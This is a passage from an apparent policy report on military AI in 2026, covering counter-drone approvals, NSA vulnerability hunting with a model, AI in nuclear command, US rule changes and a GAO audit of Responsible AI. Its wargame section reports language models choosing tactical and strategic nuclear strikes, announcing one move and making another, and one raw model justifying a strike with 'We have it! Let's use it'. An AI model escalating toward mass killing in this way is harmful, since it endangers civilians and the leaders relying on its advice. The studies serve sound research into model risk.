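Cheaper weapons rely on software in different ways. An interceptor drone chases the attacking drone and rams it or explodes nearby, often using the same kind of terminal guidance as attack drones. An AI gunsight tracks the drone and times the shot, but a soldier still chooses the target and pulls the trigger. High-power microwaves can disable the electronics of several drones at once, including friendly ones that fly into the beam. A laser shot costs little once an army has bought the laser, but the beam must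 stay on each drone for several seconds before moving to the next. Software would probably have to choose the order in which to target the drones in a swarm, and a bad choice could let the most dangerous one through.

Hegseth wants faster approval for all such weapons. In a memorandum dated 5 November, he told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of such defences. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, quotes his promise that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The memorandum keeps legal reviews but sends them to the Pentagon's top lawyers through the task force's legal adviser. It also drops a line from the earlier version about which lawyer would help coordinate reviews before fielding.

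Recording the consequences of delay is sensible, because the soldiers in Jordan died after nobody fired. But officials must now log delays, and nothing in Vincent's account suggests that they must also log approvals that turn out badly. That gives them a reason to give approval even when civilian aircraft are nearby. Hegseth called small drones "the defining threat of our time", and the memorandum followed a surge of unauthorised flights over American bases. Fear of foreign spying was one reason for the hurry, though nobody has publicly established who flew most of the drones.

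### Finding flaws before an enemy does

Cyber defence needs automation because there is far more software than people can inspect. The National Security Agency (NSA) used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems and repair them. It kept access to the model after the Pentagon banned the company's products. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, senior NSA officials argued that the work would be far more difficult without Mythos.

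The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. Defence and attack both begin with finding a flaw that the software's makers missed, which can then be repaired or exploited. The defender has some advantages, including permission to search its own systems before anyone attacks. But an intruder may need only one serious flaw, so the defender has to fix all of them, including those in old equipment that is hard to update.

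This is why a former official called giving up Mythos "unilateral disarmament". The argument is persuasive when it means using Mythos to repair American systems. Chinese hackers got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids during the Biden administration, and American experts think China is six months or less behind in the most advanced models. If they are right, the Pentagon has little time to find its weaknesses before a rival has a similar tool. The argument is less reassuring when it covers attacks on foreign networks, because China can make the same case for its own hackers, and neither government can easily tell whether the other is using its model to repair software or to prepare a break-in.

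Golden Dome will need this kind of protection too. A task force of about 100 people plans to set up basic cyber defences by the end of the year, including software that passively watches for unusual activity. Its deputy commander spoke of a "cyber warfare capability" but later stressed that it was purely defensive, according to The Vanguard USA's *JTF-Gold adds defensive cyber to its Golden Dome mission*. In 2003 a false track led one group of Patriot batteries to fire. Golden Dome's planned network will let any sensor cue any weapon, so an intruder who planted a false track in it might misdirect weapons across the country.

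### Whether defence deserves lighter rules

Defensive systems get lighter safeguards. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised missile defences from senior review and does not cover automated cyber defence at all. Hegseth's November memorandum makes it harder to refuse a counter-drone weapon.

Lighter rules are justified for a ship's gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, where waiting could kill the crew and there is little else to hit. They are much harder to justify near an airfield. The exemption depends on what a weapon is meant to hit, but in 2003 the Patriot system shot down one aircraft that its software had mistaken for a missile, and another while firing at a missile that did not exist. A better rule would also depend on what else is likely to be in the sky and how often the software makes such mistakes.

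Rivalry gives defenders a reason to automate, because the speed of the enemy's missiles limits the time to respond, but it is a poor reason to neglect preparation. Militaries can lengthen training, keep crews in their jobs longer, test systems on difficult cases and write rules before an attack, without reducing the time available to shoot.

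## AI in nuclear command and crisis decisions, 2024 to 2026

Missile defences and nuclear forces rely on many of the same satellites and radars. Governments let machines fire interceptors, but seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). North Korea and Israel are the exceptions. These promises mostly concern the final decision, but AI could influence every step before it.

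### From warning to launch order

In the United States, satellites first detect the heat of a missile's engines. Radars then track the missile, and officers judge whether it is a test, a space launch or an attack. If it looks threatening, they call an emergency conference with the president and senior advisers. The head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options and their consequences. If the president picks an option, officers confirm the president's identity and send coded orders to the crews.

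Exercises and real missile launches by North Korea and others have set off the conference, but the alert often failed to reach key advisers in time, according to Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Sometimes no adviser joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. In practically every nuclear-armed state, one leader holds the authority to order a launch, according to Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, so a mistake in what that person hears could be disastrous.

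AI could help at each of the earlier steps. In early warning, software could distinguish missile launches from fires or reflected sunlight. In attack assessment, it could estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land. Planners could use it to draft options for the president, and communications staff could use it to route orders around damaged links. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) concludes that AI improves warning and targeting but also creates weaknesses that could lead to an unintended nuclear war.

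Early warning is hard for software that learns from examples, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from. In an invented example, a program checks 1,000 launches a year and mistakes one for an attack. If a real attack came once a century, 100 of the program's 101 alarms in that time would be false. Officers with other sensors could catch most of these errors, but they would have to distrust software that is right 99.9% of the time, which can be hard, as the Patriot crews of 2003 showed.

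The Pentagon also plans to connect nuclear command and communications to the network it is building for all its forces, which relies on AI to interpret incoming data. Fujimoto and Benz report that this is one of five lines of effort in its joint command strategy. The connection could make it easier for an error in the conventional part of the network to reach the people who handle nuclear orders, though the plan does not put AI in charge of those orders.

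### What Biden and Xi agreed, and what came after

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI more carefully. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, quotes this wording and earlier and later national statements. The understanding is a political statement, not a treaty, and it defines no terms and gives neither country a way to verify the other's compliance.

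| Country | Main statement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | May 2026 |
| China | People take "ultimate responsibility", and relevant weapons stay under human control | November 2025 |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership | 2026 |
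| Britain | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times | June 2022 |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | August 2022, cited again in 2026 |

France made its commitment in a joint paper with Britain and the United States. India and Pakistan have issued similar statements. The US Congress also put a version into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, as a policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

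The American, British and French commitment is broader than Biden and Xi's because it covers "informing" a decision, which includes early warning and attack assessment. Biden and Xi's sentence covers only the decision itself, so either country could honour it while using software to write every briefing its leader received. The broader commitment still allows AI in early warning and attack assessment, provided people are involved. The Arms Control Association found no agreed guidelines on how AI may be used in nuclear operations and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle.

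Russia objects to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't clearly define them. The objection is fair, but "a decisive role" is no clearer.

China and the United States probably agreed on this point because each had its own reasons to keep humans in control. A leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would endanger their own country, whatever the rival did. The United States and Britain had each committed to human control two years before Xi joined Biden in doing so. Both China and the United States also gave up little, since their armies could still use AI for warning, planning and targeting.

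### Perimeter

Soviet engineers built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", in the 1980s so the country could retaliate even if a surprise attack killed its leaders. According to the usual account, which comes largely from former Soviet officers, leaders must first switch the system on in a crisis. Its sensors look for nuclear explosions, and it checks whether it can still reach the military high command. If it cannot, authority passes to a small crew in a bunker, who can fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still on duty. There is no public evidence that it uses AI, and little is known about how Russia has modernised it.

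Rendall and colleagues call Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If the usual account of Perimeter is right, the precedent is only partial, because the crew in the bunker still had to act. But that crew would have had little information except from the system's own sensors. Perimeter may also have made Soviet leaders less hasty, because they could be sure of retaliating without launching on a doubtful warning.

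### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how five language models behave in invented crises. In every game, eight copies of one model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day, each copy chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Each model played each of three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) ten times, for 150 games in all.

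All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated later. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario. A raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, once produced the justification "We have it! Let's use it" for a nuclear strike. It chose such strikes about 7% of the time.

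Unlike that study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human players, 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president in a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. The game had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played it separately, 80 times in each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them in this way on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine.

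All three models were more likely than the experts to choose to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon do the targeting. Telling a model that its team consisted of pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which suggests that it may be a poor tool for predicting how a particular leader would act.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals, through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

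At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for a battlefield, in 95% of the games. The only exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear force, and random accidents built into the game raised that to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which went up to complete surrender.

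Payne's most useful finding for nuclear command is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a time limit. A president who believes missiles are on their way would also face a deadline. However, the games with time limits used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, and no humans played the games for comparison.

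Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger study in August 2026. They put multiple-choice questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and China's DeepSeek-V3.2. They varied the country and the wording, asked each version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that were a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Strikes alone made up less than 2% of each model's answers.

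The gap between 2% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 choices each. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of a strike, nearly half of the games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules and from opponents provoking each other.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, but doctrine can't explain why identical runs disagreed. That disagreement would make a model a bad adviser even if its average answer were sensible. There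 was again no human baseline, so nobody knows how consistent experts would be.

The language of the prompt can also change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a board game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching always wins. Each model played each version 30 times. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English games and none of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 launched in every English game. The launch rates are weak evidence about a real crisis, because the game allowed no retaliation and its instructions didn't mention civilians. The effect of language is harder to dismiss, because the strategic situation was the same in every translation.

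### What the games can and cannot prove

Critics object that such games reward action. In Payne's game, the side that escalates further in a turn gains territory, and the outcome counts as mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war at the same time. War on the Rocks describes another experiment in which the models kept finding ways out of a crisis, even after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

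This explains much of Payne's result, but it isn't very reassuring. A model that is cautious only until someone gives it a goal would be of limited use in a headquarters, because armies also give their staff objectives, and Rivera and colleagues expected officials to do the same with real systems.

Careful instructions can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Instructing the model to consider de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and its nuclear strikes to zero. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model, and it still escalated somewhat. The added instructions were also fewer than 50 words long, so other short additions could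 presumably make a model more aggressive, and an officer in a hurry may not notice them.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that these games provide data on language models, not on how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. It plausibly attributes the escalation to the text that models learn from. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The games can't predict what a president would do, but if a president's staff used a model for advice, they would need to know how it behaves.

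No state has announced that it will let a language model make or recommend nuclear decisions, and Payne writes that nobody proposes letting one make them. The more realistic worry is that nuclear planners could gradually adopt language models without telling anyone. The Pentagon was testing five of them for military planning by July 2023, according to a Bloomberg report that Rivera and colleagues cite, and Maven now includes such models. No experiment has yet given experienced officers a simulated nuclear crisis with and without a model's advice and measured whether their decisions change.

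### How faster conventional war could shorten nuclear decisions

Even if every government keeps its promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to people, leaders could have less time to decide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country hides its nuclear missiles on trucks that move every 40 minutes, and that its enemy needs an hour to find and hit a truck. The trucks are fairly safe. If targeting software cuts that hour to 20 minutes, they are in danger, even if the enemy bought the software to hunt ordinary rocket launchers. The owner could move the trucks more often, which wears out crews and vehicles, let the crews fire on their own authority, or plan to launch at the first warning. Either of the last two options would make a mistaken launch more likely, even though a person would still make the decision.

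A missile shield that might stop the surviving missiles would add to the pressure. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against far more advanced AI. Fearon may be right, but a leader in a crisis would have to trust that those countermeasures were working.

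Fast conventional attacks, such as the strikes on sensors and communications favoured in Chinese doctrine, could also hit nuclear systems by accident. Some satellites and radio links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If software targeted one because it carried orders to conventional forces, the country that lost it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming, and the attacker would have little time to explain.

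AI could restore some of leaders' decision time, for example by identifying a false alarm in seconds. That helps only if leaders use the extra time to check the warning, and if faster attacks by their rivals don't take away more time than AI saves.

Other restraints are weakening. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals, including with tactical weapons for regional wars. A government could reduce the danger more directly by keeping warning satellites and nuclear communications off its conventional target lists than by making another promise about the launch decision, and it could start without waiting for its rivals.

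## The United States rewrites its rules, June to December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It applies to every agency with a national security role, whereas Hegseth's January memorandum covered only the Pentagon. NSPM-11 also cancelled the rules on military and intelligence AI that Joe Biden had issued in October 2024, and gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.

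### What Trump ordered

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) sets policy under four headings. "Adoption" means eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and giving staff the newest models without delay. "Adaptation" means starting from commercial or open-source systems, and building others only where security or the mission requires it. "Assurance" covers testing and reliability, and "accountability" covers civil liberties and the responsibility of commanders.

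Most of the safeguards fall under assurance. Agencies must test their systems and make sure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A system counts as controllable if people can monitor it and take corrective action "as needed". A weapon that attacks by itself would meet that definition if someone were watching and ready to stop it, so the standard is closer to a human on the loop than in the loop. A strict reading would rule out a drone that keeps hunting after losing its radio link, because nobody could then correct it. The words "as needed" allow officials a looser reading.

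Trump never mentions human judgment over the use of force, the central idea of Directive 3000.09. He refers to human oversight only to complain that competitors use military AI with little regard for it. Under accountability, he bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban does not address Amodei's concern about surveillance that existing law does not forbid.

Trump justified the order partly on the grounds that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept building and using autonomous technologies. He named no country and gave no example. He also ordered the intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign AI, including how other governments regulate it. Their findings could show whether rivals neglect safeguards, though most will presumably stay secret.

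Biden's memorandum and its accompanying guidance lapsed on the day Trump signed, but officials had until 3 September to write a new policy on AI in national security systems. Biden's guidance had banned some uses and required risk assessments, realistic tests and human oversight for others that could do serious harm. Unless officials finished early, agencies spent the summer with neither set of rules, although the Pentagon's own directives stayed in force. The replacement is supposed to resemble the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* gives reasons for dropping Biden's version that have little to do with rival countries, objecting to its "ideological mandates" and to dependence on a single supplier.

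### Who can switch a model off

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or significantly change an AI system that troops depend on. Anthropic had already shown in court that it could not access the copies of Claude it had delivered. The rule matters more for models that stay on a supplier's servers, where the supplier could quickly change the model or cut off access.

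The rule is partly a safeguard, because a unit that has tested one version of a model needs to know that it is still using that version. But the rule could also delay urgent changes. If a company discovered that its model labels ambulances as troop carriers, it could not withdraw the model or install a major correction until an official agreed, and NSPM-11 sets no time limit for an answer. A contract could solve this by naming someone who must respond at once.

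Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that show "a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum. The requirement also covers those companies' work as subcontractors. An agency head can keep such a company for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. It is unclear whether training a model to refuse certain tasks would count as such conduct. The appeals court in Washington later treated built-in refusals as manipulation under a different law, so a cautious supplier would probably assume that it would.

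The Pentagon can be strict because it has alternatives. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their models on its classified networks.

### No new directive by December

Hegseth's 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. No updated directive had become public by 5 December, and the 2023 version apparently remains in force.

The Pentagon may have finished updating the directive without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon did not tell the public it had approved its April targeting doctrine, which cites adversaries' progress in AI as a possible reason for fully autonomous systems. But it would have to tell Congress about a change to the directive within 30 days, so an update would be harder to keep secret for long. Vincent's account of the 30 November memorandum on the Autonomous Warfare Command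 mentions no new directive.

Nobody has publicly explained the delay. Ninety days was a short time to rewrite a policy that involves the military services, lawyers and several under secretaries. The previous revision also came out about two months after the old text's expiry date.

The delay may help preserve safeguards. Trump ordered the update as part of a drive to remove barriers, so the new text could well be looser. For now, the senior review, the rules on who can waive it and the testing requirements stay in place. So does the duty of commanders and operators to use these weapons with appropriate care. The 2023 revision had kept that duty, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). But ambiguities also remain, such as the one Just Security found in "target group".

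Trump's brief instructions require the new text to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The second phrase concerns who gives the orders more than how much a person decides. Hegseth must also review the directive every year. Until now the Pentagon had made one major revision in almost 14 years, which is slow for a technology that changes every few months. Annual reviews could close loopholes sooner, but they would also give officials a yearly chance to weaken a rule they dislike.

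Even a published directive would not show how the Pentagon applies it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that officials have said little about which weapons go through the review.

### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the 90-day deadline. Gallego (2026) asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. One was how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He asked the same about targets recommended by decision-support software, which the directive exempts.

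Gallego also argued that autonomous weapons could endanger American access to foreign bases and airspace. American forces need other countries' permission to station troops and fly over their territory, and a government might withdraw it if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in its country. An enemy might exploit this by tricking a poorly tested weapon into attacking the wrong people. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and how often it told allies about autonomous weapons on their soil.

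On this reasoning, rivalry is a reason to test more, because an enemy can look for a fault and exploit it at the worst moment, whereas an ordinary accident happens by chance. The argument is persuasive for weapons that rely on cameras, since both armies in Ukraine already use decoys and camouflage to fool software. Gallego gave no example of an enemy provoking such an incident, but he asked for the Pentagon's assessment partly to find out whether anyone was trying.

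Gallego also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff working on civilian harm. Hegseth had cut such staff, so the group could hardly count on borrowing specialists from elsewhere in the Pentagon.

### What Congress has passed and what it has not

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the most recent law on the subject, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the directive's senior review, and to set up a steering committee on the most advanced AI. Without these notices, an outsider would have no way to learn of a waiver. But receiving a notice does not give Congress the power to veto a waiver, and the requirement may not cover tests that Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board waives under other policies.

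Lawmakers proposed more rules for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, which connects them to Hegseth's "any lawful use" order and the dispute with Anthropic. House members have sought controls on AI for targeting and planning, in addition to the programme to record AI incidents. None of these proposals had become law by 5 December because the Senate had not passed its version of the defence bill.

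The Senate committee also wants a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, much like the one Hegseth announced. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that section 917 of the bill would give the command a separate budget line and the authority to run its own operational tests, which show whether a weapon works in realistic conditions. The services already test their own weapons, but independent supervision would become more important because the command would also be under pressure to get drones to the troops quickly.

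Accounts differ on whether creating the command requires a law. Vincent writes that it does. National Law Review says that the president could create it under existing authority and notify Congress within 60 days, but that the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. Its commander would need Senate confirmation either way. If National Law Review is right, Congress could still demand testing rules in return for those powers.

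Democrats take over the committees on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins and unfinished bills lapse. In its briefing *Defense Readout* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig expects Jack Reed to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Reed has called for "standards, and rules of the road" for military AI. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Reed and two other Democratic senators, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote on 21 September that they were increasingly concerned that agencies were putting faster adoption of AI ahead of governance.

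The Democrats' majorities would be too small to override a veto by Trump. By 12 November they had at least 255 seats in the House and, with allied independents, 55 in the Senate. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Their best chance is to put the rules into a defence bill that Trump needs for other reasons.

### The Responsible AI audit

The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". It grew out of the ethical principles of 2020. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, set six tenets to put those principles into practice. They cover governance, troops' trust in the systems they use, how those systems are developed and bought, their formal requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. A plan with 64 tasks followed in 2022. It presents safeguards as a way to adopt AI faster, on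 the theory that troops will hesitate to use AI they do not trust.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, audited this work. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR report, reports that officials on four of the ten projects said requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and that officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

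The answer about requirements is more serious. A requirement is the Pentagon's formal statement of what a system must do. If it doesn't mention safety or monitoring, the contractor has little reason to build them in and the testers may have nothing to check. Not knowing about monitoring may be more excusable, because some of the projects were at an early stage.

Other answers were more encouraging. All ten organisations had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Officials on six projects had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four had not. Careful teams are supposed to find risks, so the six should not be counted as failures. The other four may have had safer systems or may not have looked hard enough.

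GAO warned against generalising from the survey's ten projects, which are fewer than 3% of the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. Officials thought the true total was higher. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025. Their answers show that Responsible AI was already patchy when the push for speed began, but they predate Hegseth's AI strategy by months and NSPM-11 by almost a year, so they cannot show how either document affected safeguards.

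Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, "not a department instruction". So teams that ignored them were not clearly breaking a rule. Some also had practical difficulties. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps lacked the Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force said companies would not reveal enough about their models' data and algorithms. Better staffing might fix the Marine Corps' problem, but the Air Force would need different contracts.

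### Three people out of ten

The Pentagon division in charge of Responsible AI has been understaffed for years. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for it, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to hire more while they restructured the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, to which the division belongs. That office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it moved one level down, to the under secretary for research and engineering.

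The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the Pentagon also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risks. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan, and 29 of the 64 were unfinished in April 2026.

GAO recommended writing a charter for the council and giving the division enough staff. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. The audit had come out only eight days earlier, so it was too soon to tell much about whether the Pentagon would follow through.

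The meaning of Responsible AI also changed in January. GAO found that under Hegseth's strategy it now involves using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Pentagon had presented Responsible AI as a set of checks on its own systems, and Hegseth added a demand that suppliers drop their restrictions on lawful military use. The 2021 tenets still exist, so an official who reports progress on Responsible AI in 2026 could mean either better testing or contracts with fewer supplier restrictions.

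### Who tests the weapons

In a memorandum of 28 May 2025, before any of the 2026 orders, Hegseth cut the office that independently oversees operational tests of major weapons to 46 people, about half its previous size. He said the change would remove redundant work, save money and help field weapons faster. The services still run most of the tests, but fewer independent experts now check their plans and results, at a time when autonomous weapons are making both more complicated.

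Old testing methods are also a problem. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's policies with what leading companies do. The companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly as the design changes, keep asking for users' feedback and use "digital twins", detailed computer models of the product. Pentagon policy for most large weapon programmes required little of this. Of GAO's 13 recommendations, the Pentagon and the services accepted seven in full and five in part, and the Navy rejected one. All 13 were still open in March 2026.

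As with immature technology, checking early could save time. Testers who join a programme late tend to find faults when they are expensive to fix, and programme managers then blame the tests for the delay. Earlier testing would find the same faults while engineers were still changing the design. The Pentagon could therefore have tried to speed up programmes by improving its tests before it cut the office that oversees them.

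Hegseth chose to shorten reviews for counter-drone weapons. In the first version of his memorandum, signed on 28 September, he wanted lawyers to finish within about ten days of getting the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that one service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This should save time without much danger, as long as officials check that the use really is the same, since a jammer that is safe at a desert base may not be safe beside an airport.

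Hegseth also told officials to give interim approval before the paperwork is complete if tests point to "low or manageable risk". Units get protection sooner, but a temporary approval can easily become permanent if nobody checks when it expires. The Pentagon says existing rules on the use of these weapons have not changed (announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*).

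### Stricter rules for AI-written code

At least one safeguard became stricter during the same months. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, signed new guidance on 31 August. The guidance took effect on 8 September, five days after the deadline for the autonomy directive.

Davies required human approval for changes that affect safety or security, and made developers responsible for any code an AI system writes for them. They must review and test it about as rigorously as code written by hand. According to MeriTalk, they must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used. If a model later turns out to insert a particular flaw, the Pentagon can search for every program written with it. Developers may not put non-public information into outside AI tools, and suppliers must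 promise not to train public models on the Pentagon's data.

Davies's guidance describes AI as a "force multiplier" for speed and quality, and also aims to increase software reuse. The Pentagon tightened a rule while trying to go faster, which is evidence against the idea that competition always weakens safeguards. This may have been easier here because insecure code endangers the Pentagon's own networks. The guidance does not cover whether a correctly written program should choose a target.

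### Which delays rivalry explains

| Order or plan | Deadline or starting date | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|
| Update of Directive 3000.09 | Due 3 September 2026 | No new text public by 5 December |
| Standard test methods for national security AI, under NSPM-11 | Due 3 October 2026 | Officials review them first and need not publish them |
| Ten Responsible AI posts | Authorised in 2023 | Three filled in February 2026 |
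| 64 Responsible AI tasks | Plan issued in 2022 | 29 unfinished in April 2026 |
| Charter for the Responsible AI council | Recommended 14 October 2026 | Not issued by 22 October |
| New policies on weapons testing | Mostly due between the end of 2026 and January 2028 | All 13 recommendations open in March 2026 |
| Guidance on AI-written code | Took effect 8 September 2026 | In force |
| Fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act | Fiscal year began 1 October 2026 | House passed its bill, Senate had not |

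Most of these delays have ordinary causes. The Responsible AI council stopped meeting while Biden was still president, for reasons unrelated to China. The Pentagon told GAO in 2024 that it needed more money to finish defining its AI workforce, and GAO's recommendation that it do so was still open a year later. The Air Force is working on Pentagon-wide testing policies before it revises its own. Disputes over Iran and spending delayed the defence bill in Congress.

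Rivalry better explains what leaders chose to speed up. Trump cited competitors when he ordered faster adoption and cancelled Biden's rules, and Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX in January that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future". In the same speech, he called it unacceptable that staffing and committee work took months or years. Neither man named a foreign weapon that made it necessary to drop a particular safeguard, and both had other reasons to dislike the old rules.

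Officials can weaken a safeguard without repealing it by prioritizing other work. In September Hegseth gave the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office 30 days to create a faster approval process for counter-drone systems. The office had left seven of its ten Responsible AI posts empty and had no comparable deadline to fill them.

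## International rules, to the Geneva conference of November 2026

The Pentagon can change its directive on autonomous weapons by itself, but changing a treaty would require other governments to agree. Diplomats have discussed a treaty on these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which countries adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm people indiscriminately. Its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Supporters of a treaty want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

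### How one country can stop the others

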